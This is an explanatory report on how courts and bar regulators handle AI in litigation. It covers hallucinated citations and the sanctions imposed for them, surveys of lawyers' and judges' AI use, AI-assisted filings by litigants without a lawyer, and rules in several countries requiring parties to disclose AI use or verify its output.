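# Human Oversight and Litigant Choice over AI in Legal Proceedings

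## How AI entered legal proceedings and who answers for what

In many countries, lawyers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to research and draft, people without a lawyer use it to write their claims, court offices use it to transcribe and translate, and some judges use it to summarise case papers or draft rulings. Courts, legislatures and bar associations have responded with rules on human oversight, which means any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop what an AI system does. A smaller group of rules covers whether litigants may choose to refuse AI, or agree to more of it than the law would otherwise allow.

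Older court AI makes predictions from past data. Its best-known product is the risk score, a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) attributes American courts' caution about AI partly to early problems with such tools. Brazil and China, by contrast, have built AI into their courts on a large scale.

The newer kind reached the general public on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It uses a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can write, summarise and answer questions. The model produces its reply a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply is true. The result can be a hallucination, which is output that reads as sound but is invented or wrong, such as a citation to a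 case that does not exist. The definition in the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) also covers misstatements of real evidence, precedents and statutes. These can be harder to spot, because a reader who looks up the case will find that it exists. The remedy is verification, which means checking the output against the judgment, statute or evidence itself, and this uses up some of the time that the tool saves.

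### The course of a civil claim

In this invented example, a bakery owner's new oven fails within a month and the supplier will not refund the price. Lawyers, litigants or courts somewhere already use AI for nearly all the stages below, though it would be hard to find one court where AI has a part in every stage.

The owner wants to know whether the claim is worth bringing, and may well ask a chatbot. At this point, no one checks the answer before the owner relies on it. If it gives the wrong time limit, the owner may lose the claim and never learn why. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the testing firm Vals AI and its partner NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met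 only 30% to 50% of the criteria. For someone without a lawyer, the name of the right office is often more useful than the legal explanation.

Suppose the owner hires a lawyer, who uses AI to look for the relevant statute and earlier judgments. The lawyer relies on the results, and the client relies on the lawyer. Once the lawyer cites them in a filing, the judge and the supplier's lawyers rely on the results too. A missed precedent hurts the client, while an invented one also costs the supplier money because someone on the supplier's side has to look for it.

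Drafting comes next, and it matters a good deal who does it. A model asked for a persuasive statement of claim may add a date or a telephone call that the client never mentioned. A self-represented litigant, meaning a party who conducts a case without a lawyer, can easily catch that sort of error but is poorly placed to catch an error of law. The reverse is true for a lawyer. If neither of them notices the invented detail, the supplier has to answer a baseless allegation, and the owner's credibility suffers when this comes out.

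The papers then go to the court office. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the Indian draft would allow AI to check new filings for defects, prepare daily case lists, schedule hearings and help decide which cases come first. Court staff rely on the output, but the party whose filing is returned or whose case slips down the list bears the delay, and may not know that software was involved. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate interviewed in the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), saw no great danger in AI-assisted listing but warned that such a tool would rely only on what the parties had written, which is not always a fair account of the dispute.

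At the hearing, the engineer who installed the oven gives evidence, perhaps in another language. The High Court in the Indian state of Kerala has made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements, according to a Hindi-language report by the news outlet Jagran (2026). Indian courts also use AI to translate judgments into more than 15 languages. The judge relies on the transcript of the engineer's evidence when writing the decision weeks later. If the software drops a "not" from an answer and nobody in the room notices, the side that needed that answer bears the loss.

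Before deciding, the judge may ask an AI system for a summary of the file. Ferrari and colleagues, one of them a Brazilian federal judge, describe judges spending hours on long electronic files that differ from one another in only a few features. Summaries save the most time on such files, but they can also do the most damage there, because those few features may decide the case and a party will not know if the summary omits its best point.

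At the ruling stage, a national system in China finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, as Ferrari and colleagues report, and Brazilian courts are building their own generative tools for core judicial work. The worry is that judges will delegate decisions they are bound to make themselves. If a judge signs a bad draft, it harms the losing party at once, and it harms later litigants if other courts follow it. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India identified six hallucinated judgments in an order of the country's company law tribunal, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

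Appeal judges can check a point of law for themselves, but on the facts they mostly work from the trial record, and in many systems they defer to the trial judge's findings. They therefore have a fair chance of catching an invented precedent in the oven judgment, but a much smaller chance of catching the missing "not" in the transcript.

### How many people use it

Three American surveys from 2026 found that well over half of lawyers use AI, and the two that give earlier figures show a steep rise. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common purpose, and 59% of non-users cited ethical concerns as a reason. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on responses from more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What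 Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported weekly use, and the share using AI three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the gap between 62% and 83% means little.

Judges are more hesitant. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom replied. Of those, 38.4% had never used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Research was again the main use, at 30.0%, with document review at 15.5%. Judges tended to use tools built for law, whereas the Texas attorneys who used AI named ChatGPT about twice as often as the leading legal product. About one judge in four had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 45.5% said that court administrators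 had offered no training.

Fewer than a quarter of those surveyed replied, so these figures may not be representative. Judges keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it quietly may have preferred not to, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. Only six appeal judges took part, too few to support any conclusion about appeals.

The evidence on self-represented litigants comes mostly from court records. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share filed by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.30% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Their average quarterly filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by represented plaintiffs fell slightly. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age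 of AI*, used overlapping records and found nearly the same rise, from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

Neither study can establish how much of this growth is due to AI, because everyone gained access to the tools at the same time and there is no comparison group. The timing and pattern of the growth are consistent with AI playing a part. Shah and Levy found growth in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to set out a story clearly, and almost none in patent or securities litigation. They also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and too few from self-represented litigants, so 18% is not the rate among people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson estimates the rate for that group at 13.9%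 over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, based only on freely drafted complaints in two large categories of case.

In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software engineering manager named Zhong calls AI a "game changer" for people like him. He speaks English as a second language, has no legal training, and used AI to draft complaints with his son. In Cohen-Sasson's data, however, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others, and the AI group won no more often. This does not prove that AI made the complaints worse. People with weaker cases or no experience of court may be more likely to use it, and Cohen-Sasson did find more first-time filers in the AI group.

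Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after these AI tools appeared and found that outcomes changed little, with clear wins under 1% throughout. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, by a writer sceptical of legal technology for the public, takes a more hopeful view of their findings than they do, treating them as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court. The extra reading for courts is easier to see. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before the tools existed.

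### The models in late 2026

Companies now build specialist legal products on the general models. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a legal version of GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) names Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers, among the customers who will be able to build on it.

LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, gives a rough measure of AI systems' ability. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. These scores are so close that the benchmark hardly separates the best systems any more. A high score on its set tasks also does not guarantee that every citation in a forty-page brief is real.

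*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a more realistic test from July 2025. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked. The model, now well over a year old, sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky still concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Errors have become rarer and better written, which makes oversight harder because readers have less reason to look for them.

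### Responsibility, notice and refusal

Suppose the judge in the oven case did use AI to prepare the ruling. Who is responsible if the ruling cites a case that does not exist? Did anyone have to tell the owner and the supplier that AI was used? Could either of them have refused its use? Discussions of human oversight often treat these as one question, although a legal system can settle any one of them without settling the others.

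Responsibility determines whose ruling an appeal court overturns or which lawyer pays the penalty. A person is responsible whether or not anyone else knew about the AI. Under the Indian draft, for example, an officer who decides with AI assistance remains accountable and cannot plead hallucination. Such a rule mostly takes effect after the damage, and only if someone discovers the error. It also does not ensure that the responsible person looked closely, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Some rules therefore also require a human in the loop, a person who must review each output before it takes effect.

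Party disclosure means that a lawyer or litigant tells the court AI was used in a filing. Court notice means that the court tells the parties it has used AI in their case or will do so. A duty to give one does not imply a duty to give the other, and neither duty follows from being responsible for AI material. England and Wales, Australia and parts of Canada make lawyers verify AI material but generally don't require them to disclose it, as the Supreme Court Observer points out, whereas the Indian draft would require a declaration with the filing. The bakery owner's lawyer would be responsible for a false citation under either approach, but would have to disclose the use of AI only under the Indian draft.

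Parties can refuse AI under an opt-out, which lets them reject AI that would otherwise be used, or an opt-in, which allows AI only if they agree beforehand. An opt-out is of little use without notice, since parties cannot object to a tool they do not know about. Parties may also receive notice but have no right to refuse. Some arbitrations (private proceedings that the parties choose in place of a court) now start from an award proposed by AI, and the parties' consent to that procedure does not by itself settle who answers for a mistake in the award.

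### Four instruments and their status

Four sets of rules come up repeatedly in this field, and they differ a great deal in legal force.

India's draft Regulations are the most detailed of them but have the least force. The Supreme Court of India published them for comment on 3 June 2026, and the deadline for comments appears to have moved from 20 June to 15 July. Jagran still described them as a draft on 24 November, and there is no sign that any court has adopted them. If they are adopted, the Chief Justice of India would set the starting date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would set it for that court and the courts and tribunals below it. Different provisions could start on different dates.

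China's Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* on 8 December 2022, with effect from the same day. They apply nationwide and remain valid. They are judicial policy, which directs the work of the courts but is not a statute. They appeared eight days after ChatGPT was released, before anyone had much experience with such tools in court.

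The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds directly in every member state. It classes many uses of AI by courts as high-risk, so they are lawful but carry extra duties. Those duties do not apply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to AI that helps judges research and apply the law.

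California's rule of court 10.430, on generative AI, binds the state's trial and appeal courts. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted the rule in July 2025, and it took effect on 1 September 2025.

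## The lawyer's responsibility for filings prepared with AI

If the bakery owner's lawyer files a statement of claim drafted by an AI system, the lawyer is responsible for everything in it. This duty long predates AI, and in US federal trial courts it comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule requires a lawyer to sign each pleading and written motion, or the party to sign personally if they have no lawyer. Anyone who presents such a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have or will probably have supporting evidence, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

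The certificate covers the lawyer's inquiry as well as its result. A lawyer who relies on a citation from an AI system without opening the case has not made a reasonable inquiry, even if the lawyer sincerely believes the case is real, so the tool's error is no defence. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge who raises the problem without such a request need not allow that time. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter a repetition, and the lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility for the breach.

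England and Wales have no direct counterpart to this certificate for legal argument. Lawyers there have a duty under their professional codes not to mislead the court. A judge can make a lawyer pay costs wasted by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, or refer the lawyer to a regulator. The High Court can also call lawyers to a Hamid hearing, where it uses its inherent power to enforce their duties, and in the worst cases it can start contempt proceedings. According to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, the court has confirmed that anyone who researches with AI, and any lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them professionally.

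### Competence, candour and supervision

The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, applied its model conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is not directly binding, because the states license and discipline lawyers, but most states base their rules on the association's model, and courts cite the opinion.

To be competent under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. They need not become experts in AI, but they must keep their knowledge up to date and may not let the tool replace their own judgment. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises.

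The duty of candour requires a lawyer to review the AI's analysis and citations before filing and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and a failure to mention controlling authority. A brief whose citations are all genuine can still breach this duty if it omits a binding decision against the client's position. A lawyer who discovers after filing that a statement of law was false must correct it.

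Managing lawyers have a duty of supervision even if they have never used the AI tool themselves. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the opinion obliges them to "establish clear policies" on permitted use. They must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow the conduct rules, which in practice means training them. The opinion also covers fees, confidentiality and the client's consent to the use of AI.

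### From *Mata* to invented quotations

A lawsuit over a passenger's injury on an Avianca flight made the problem famous. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers could not find cases that ChatGPT had invented, and when the court asked for copies, the two lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his reason: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based on their conscious avoidance and misleading statements to the court.

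Nearly three years later, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a failure that was harder to spot. The defendant had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing against a longer sentence for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Westlaw, to create a first draft. The lawyer spent six hours working in that file and adding to the draft, then filed it. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

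The judges first noticed that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when it had upheld one. The court had set aside an increase in *Anthony*, but on a point about counting participants that had nothing to do with Farris. Software that only checks whether a case exists would have passed both citations, though anyone who read *Washington* would have seen the error.

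On 23 February 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to supply copies of his authorities and explain who wrote the briefs, whether they used AI and how they checked the citations. He replied on time and admitted everything. He said he was new to the program and had never faced discipline in a 40-year career. The judges credited his candour but held that it did not help him that the cases were real or that the tool came from a trusted supplier. They also held that leaving a staff member to supervise the AI's work fell short of his duty.

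On 3 April the court denied the lawyer any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent copies of the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar, but did not fine him. Farris got a new lawyer and new briefs, so he had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

Three weeks earlier the same court had been much harsher. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) listed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact by two Tennessee lawyers. When the court asked them to explain, they accused it of harassment and argued that its order was void because the clerk had signed it. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and the two together to pay the city's reasonable legal fees for three appeals and double its costs. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for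 Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total above $100,000.

Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so the court relied on other powers. The appellate rule on frivolous appeals allowed it to award fees and costs to the city. It imposed the $15,000 fines under its inherent authority, which requires bad faith or something close to it. The lawyers' reply to the court helped to meet that standard, and both had previously been disciplined for lack of candour.

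Other courts also consider how a lawyer responds when a problem with a filing is discovered. Vaquill AI describes *Fletcher v. Experian*, where the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that the amount would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also noted that early disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty.

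### The duty of those in charge

In the leading English case, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), a pupil (trainee) barrister drafted grounds for a claim against the council, citing five cases that did not exist. The instructing solicitor was a charity, Haringey Law Centre, which dismissed the errors as "cosmetic" when the council's lawyers asked about the cases. Ritchie ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, according to RPC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risks for Litigation Lawyers*, and required a report to both regulators.

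The matter then went to a Hamid hearing before two senior judges. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) also covers a £90 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor relied on his client's legal research. That research contained 18 fictitious cases. The solicitor had not used AI himself, but he had put the research before the court and was responsible for checking it.

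The pupil denied using AI for the drafting. The judges reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake cases or given untrue evidence about how they came to be included, and that either would be contempt, but they decided not to start contempt proceedings. Legal Cheek reports that the judges did not hold the instructing solicitor or his paralegal responsible for the fake cases.

The part of the judgment that matters most beyond the case itself requires heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services under them understands and meets these duties when using AI. Legal Futures' *Court issues stark warning to lawyers over AI-generated fake cases* reports that the court will ask at future Hamid hearings whether they did. An American example suggests that a policy and a training course may satisfy a court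 without preventing the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. His firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he corrected the filing, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

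The English warning has not stopped every lawyer from citing fictitious cases either. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### The Charlotin database

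Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. His count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 worldwide (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

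Most of the people in the file have no lawyer. Vaquill AI downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear, and the list includes suspected and disputed cases.

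In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases with American lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the American profession, and a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief before a deadline, so this doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless.

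Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the allegation was unconfirmed. An entry may record a fine, a warning or no penalty. Charlotin notes that the database does not track the larger number of fake citations that courts never mention. An error appears only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. Invented cases are easier to notice than misread ones, so the database probably misses a larger share of misreadings, the kind of error in *Farris*.

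The count also cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to prepare. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 40 million American cases since January 2023 by the entries known at the time and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This is reassuring about the courts' work as a whole, but it is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used it and many that ended without anyone citing a precedent.

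### Agents and the cost of checking

In *Farris*, one person uploaded documents and another edited the draft. An AI agent can do much more of the work alone. It can plan the research, run dozens of searches, decide which results to follow and write the brief. With access to the filing system, it could also submit the brief. The lawyer still has to sign the filing, despite seeing only the end of this process.

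The lawyer who signs a filing can check everything on the page by opening each authority, finding the quotation, reading enough to see whether the case supports the point, and comparing the facts with the record. For example, checking 40 citations at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. The lawyer in *Farris* worked on his first brief for six hours but still missed three false quotations because he spent the time adding to the draft.

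The agent's omissions are much harder to check. A log of its searches may show which cases it opened and rejected, but not which searches it should have run. To be confident that no binding decision is missing, the lawyer has to repeat at least part of the research, which reduces the work saved by using the agent.

A second AI system could do some of the checking. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, could find them using legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of citations that led to a different case from the one named, and 82.6% of false quotations. It also caught 84.0% of real cases that did not support the argument, missing about one in six. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references,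 mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Newer models may well read cases better, but they cannot check page references without access to those numbers.

Such a checker helps find errors, but it is unclear whether a lawyer may rely on it alone. Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, which might in time justify lighter review of a well-tested agent. A California appeal court was stricter in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. In a passage Judge Bush quotes, it said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally "read and verified". For citations in court papers, the stricter standard is safer for now.

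In federal courts, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if the lawyer authorised it and their name is in the signature block. If a lawyer gives an AI agent standing permission to file, a court would probably treat each filing as signed by the lawyer, even though the lawyer had made no inquiry into it. The lawyer would clearly be responsible, but no human would have overseen the filing.

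### Do the existing duties suffice?

Many American judges think they need no special rule for AI. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit pointed to its power to discipline lawyers and its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. It had earlier considered a circuit-wide certificate of AI use and declined to adopt one. LexBlog also sees no need for a special rule, arguing that lawyers are responsible for AI's mistakes just as they are for a typist's or a junior's.

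A duty to check authorities applies to any tool, including future ones, so the court need not establish which one the lawyer used. That is often impossible. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, Vaquill AI found only 117 that name a tool. A rule aimed at chatbots might also not have covered the lawyer in *Farris*, who used a product made for lawyers. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) had already shown that such products make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error rates as 17% to 33%, though the tools have changed since those tests.

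The comparison between AI and a junior lawyer is weaker when it comes to preventing errors. A junior who invents a case risks their career and so has strong reason to admit doubt, whereas an AI system faces no such risk, and its invented citations look just like real ones. The existing duties settle who is to blame, but they prevent errors only if lawyers change their habits in response.

The evidence on that is mixed, and the early evidence is discouraging. *Mata* was widely publicised in 2023, yet by Vaquill AI's count the American entries for lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Judge Bush chose $15,000 partly because smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". Some lawyers did not learn even from their own cases. Pfefferkorn found five with more than one entry, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within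 30 days. A New Jersey lawyer fined $6,000 in December 2025 had already been sanctioned elsewhere and taken a course on generative AI, according to Charlotin's notes. A Michigan lawyer who had cited non-existent cases used AI to help write the correction, which repeated the same kind of failure, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

Sanctions may have prevented some errors even though the total rose. Lawyers' use of AI also grew quickly over the same years, so the rate of error per filing may have fallen.

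More recently, the quarterly count has fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of that fall may disappear, because the counts for recent quarters will probably keep growing as Charlotin finds more cases. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions.

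If the fall is real, sanctions are one possible cause, but Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues' test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models gives some reason to doubt that the free ones have improved. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, still invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models did. However, that test came before the fall, and models have improved a lot since. A better test would compare lawyers with self-represented litigants quarter by quarter, because better models should help both groups, while fines on lawyers should mainly change lawyers' behaviour. The published quarterly totals don't allow this comparison because they combine the two groups.

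My own guess would be worth little here, and so would anyone's until someone makes that comparison.

### People without a lawyer

If the bakery owner sues without a lawyer, Rule 11 applies to the owner's signature too, and the owner certifies the same inquiry as a lawyer would, without having learned how to make one. Because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, a judge can expect less of a beginner. In Charlotin's entries for December 2025, self-represented litigants usually received a warning or no penalty, but a California appeal court ordered one to pay $64,235 in a fine and costs, and a bankruptcy court in Delaware dismissed another's complaint.

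A warning comes too late to help with the filing that prompted it. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts explain the risk beforehand, and point to New Jersey's guide for self-represented litigants, which did not mention AI in its December 2024 version. Training alone would not solve the problem, because many American judgments are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis. In Canada, a free public database called CanLII covers every jurisdiction, so a court can fairly expect anyone to look a case up. The Free Law Project, the American charity Hicks writes for, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, but the free collections are incomplete. If the bakery owner searches one and finds nothing, the case may be invented or it may be behind a paywall.

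## Telling the court that a filing was prepared with AI

The bakery owner's lawyer is responsible for the statement of claim whether or not anyone else knows AI wrote part of it. Some courts still want to be told, so that the judge or the opponent can check that part more closely. Courts disagree about how much AI use is worth reporting. Some proposals would require a declaration for almost any AI tool, while others would require none for a lawyer's arguments.

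### The Indian draft

The broadest duty is in the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations. Under regulation 43(3), anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit "any document, pleading, or evidence" must disclose this on filing, in a declaration or certificate. Annexure I sets out the form of the certificate, but the regulation itself requires disclosure only of the material's "AI-assisted character". Under regulation 43(4), the court can then ask which system the party used, how much the tool contributed and how the party checked the output.

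Using AI triggers the duty to file a certificate, even if none of the AI's words remain in the final text. The definition of AI hardly narrows this duty, because it excludes general-purpose software only if the software has no AI embedded in it, and many word processors now do. On a literal reading, a lawyer who lets a word processor finish a sentence has to file a certificate.

The draft's definition of generative AI also contains a heavier duty, which forbids anyone to file generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through a "designated centralised mechanism". Regulation 44 would create an AI Content Verification Authority to manage the standards and tools for this. If courts applied the definition as written, the lawyer's own check would not be enough. Regulation 44 sets no time limit for the authority's work, which would matter to anyone filing on the last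 permitted day.

Regulation 43(5) adds a separate disclosure for synthetic data, meaning AI-made text, sound or images that imitate real material, such as a generated video of the oven failing. Under regulation 43(6), a person who submits AI material that turns out to be false or misleading bears full responsibility, cannot blame the AI, and faces whatever order the court thinks fit. The regulation has no matching provision for someone who files an accurate document without disclosing the use of AI, so a court would have to rely on its general powers to punish that omission.

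### Declaring only what AI wrote

Canada's rule is narrower. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration only if a document prepared for litigation includes content that AI created or generated. The declaration goes in the first paragraph and covers either the whole document or specific paragraphs. Its stated purpose is only to notify the court and the other parties so that they can "govern themselves accordingly". In the original notice of December 2023, the court also told lawyers and parties to verify the AI content themselves, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI-Generated Content*.

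The Canadian rule leaves out much of what the Indian draft includes, because a tool that corrects a comma creates no content. The rule is weakest on edited text, where its application depends on how much the lawyer rewrote, which only the lawyer knows. If a lawyer asks for a paragraph and rewrites half of it, the document still includes generated content, but it arguably does not if the lawyer rewrites every sentence and keeps only the order of the points.

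The Xiamen Maritime Court in China instead based the duty to disclose on the importance of the AI use. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a case about the validity of an arbitration agreement, in which the court noted that the claimant's lawyer might have used AI. The court held that anyone whose use of AI may materially affect the substance of a case must disclose it fully. The lawyer had to name the tools, explain their purpose, identify the affected passages and confirm that a qualified person had reviewed them.

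In September 2025 the court turned this into trial guidelines for all litigants. They reportedly apply when a party uses AI for evidence, for material facts or for anything that might affect the outcome. The party must then disclose the generated passages, the tool and its settings, the input data and prompts, and the method of checking. This is far more than Canada requires. The last condition may cover most of a brief, since lawyers write most of it to affect the outcome. The institute's account mentions no penalty for failing to disclose.

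### Certifying the check, or keeping AI out

A court can also ask whether someone checked the work. The Supreme Court of New South Wales does this in Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025 and summarised in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). If a lawyer prepares written submissions with AI, the author must state in them that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case.

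The practice note is stricter for affidavits and witness statements, which must state that AI was not used to generate their content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask for permission to use AI for an attachment, but must give details of the proposed use.

A good reason to treat witnesses differently is that the value of a witness statement depends on the witness's own memory and choice of words, whereas a judge can check a legal argument against the cases, whoever wrote it. Suppose the engineer who installed the oven writes "I think the warning light was on", and a model deletes "I think" to make the sentence clearer. The supplier's lawyers have nothing to compare the new version with, and may never learn that the engineer was unsure.

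England and Wales may soon make the same distinction. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure there, published its interim proposals in February 2026. It saw no need for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments (written outlines of legal argument), as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. For trial witness statements, the lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

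The final report of October 2026 kept this division but changed the declaration. According to *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026), witnesses of fact would themselves declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result, not the tool. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) notes that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. A witness could therefore dictate a statement to transcription software and still sign the declaration.

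That change has a drawback. A lawyer has professional duties and usually knows which software the firm used, but a witness may not know that a paralegal ran the draft through a model. The word "influenced" is also hard for a lay person to apply.

Expert witnesses may use AI under the proposals, but if it generated or influenced the substance of their report, they would have to disclose this in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The interim report cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 experts said they had used AI in that role, and *Kohls v. Ellison*, an American case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally submitted false information. One English judge has already told experts to be open about AI use (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The council's wider scheme still needs action from the Civil Procedure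 Rule Committee, which writes the rules.

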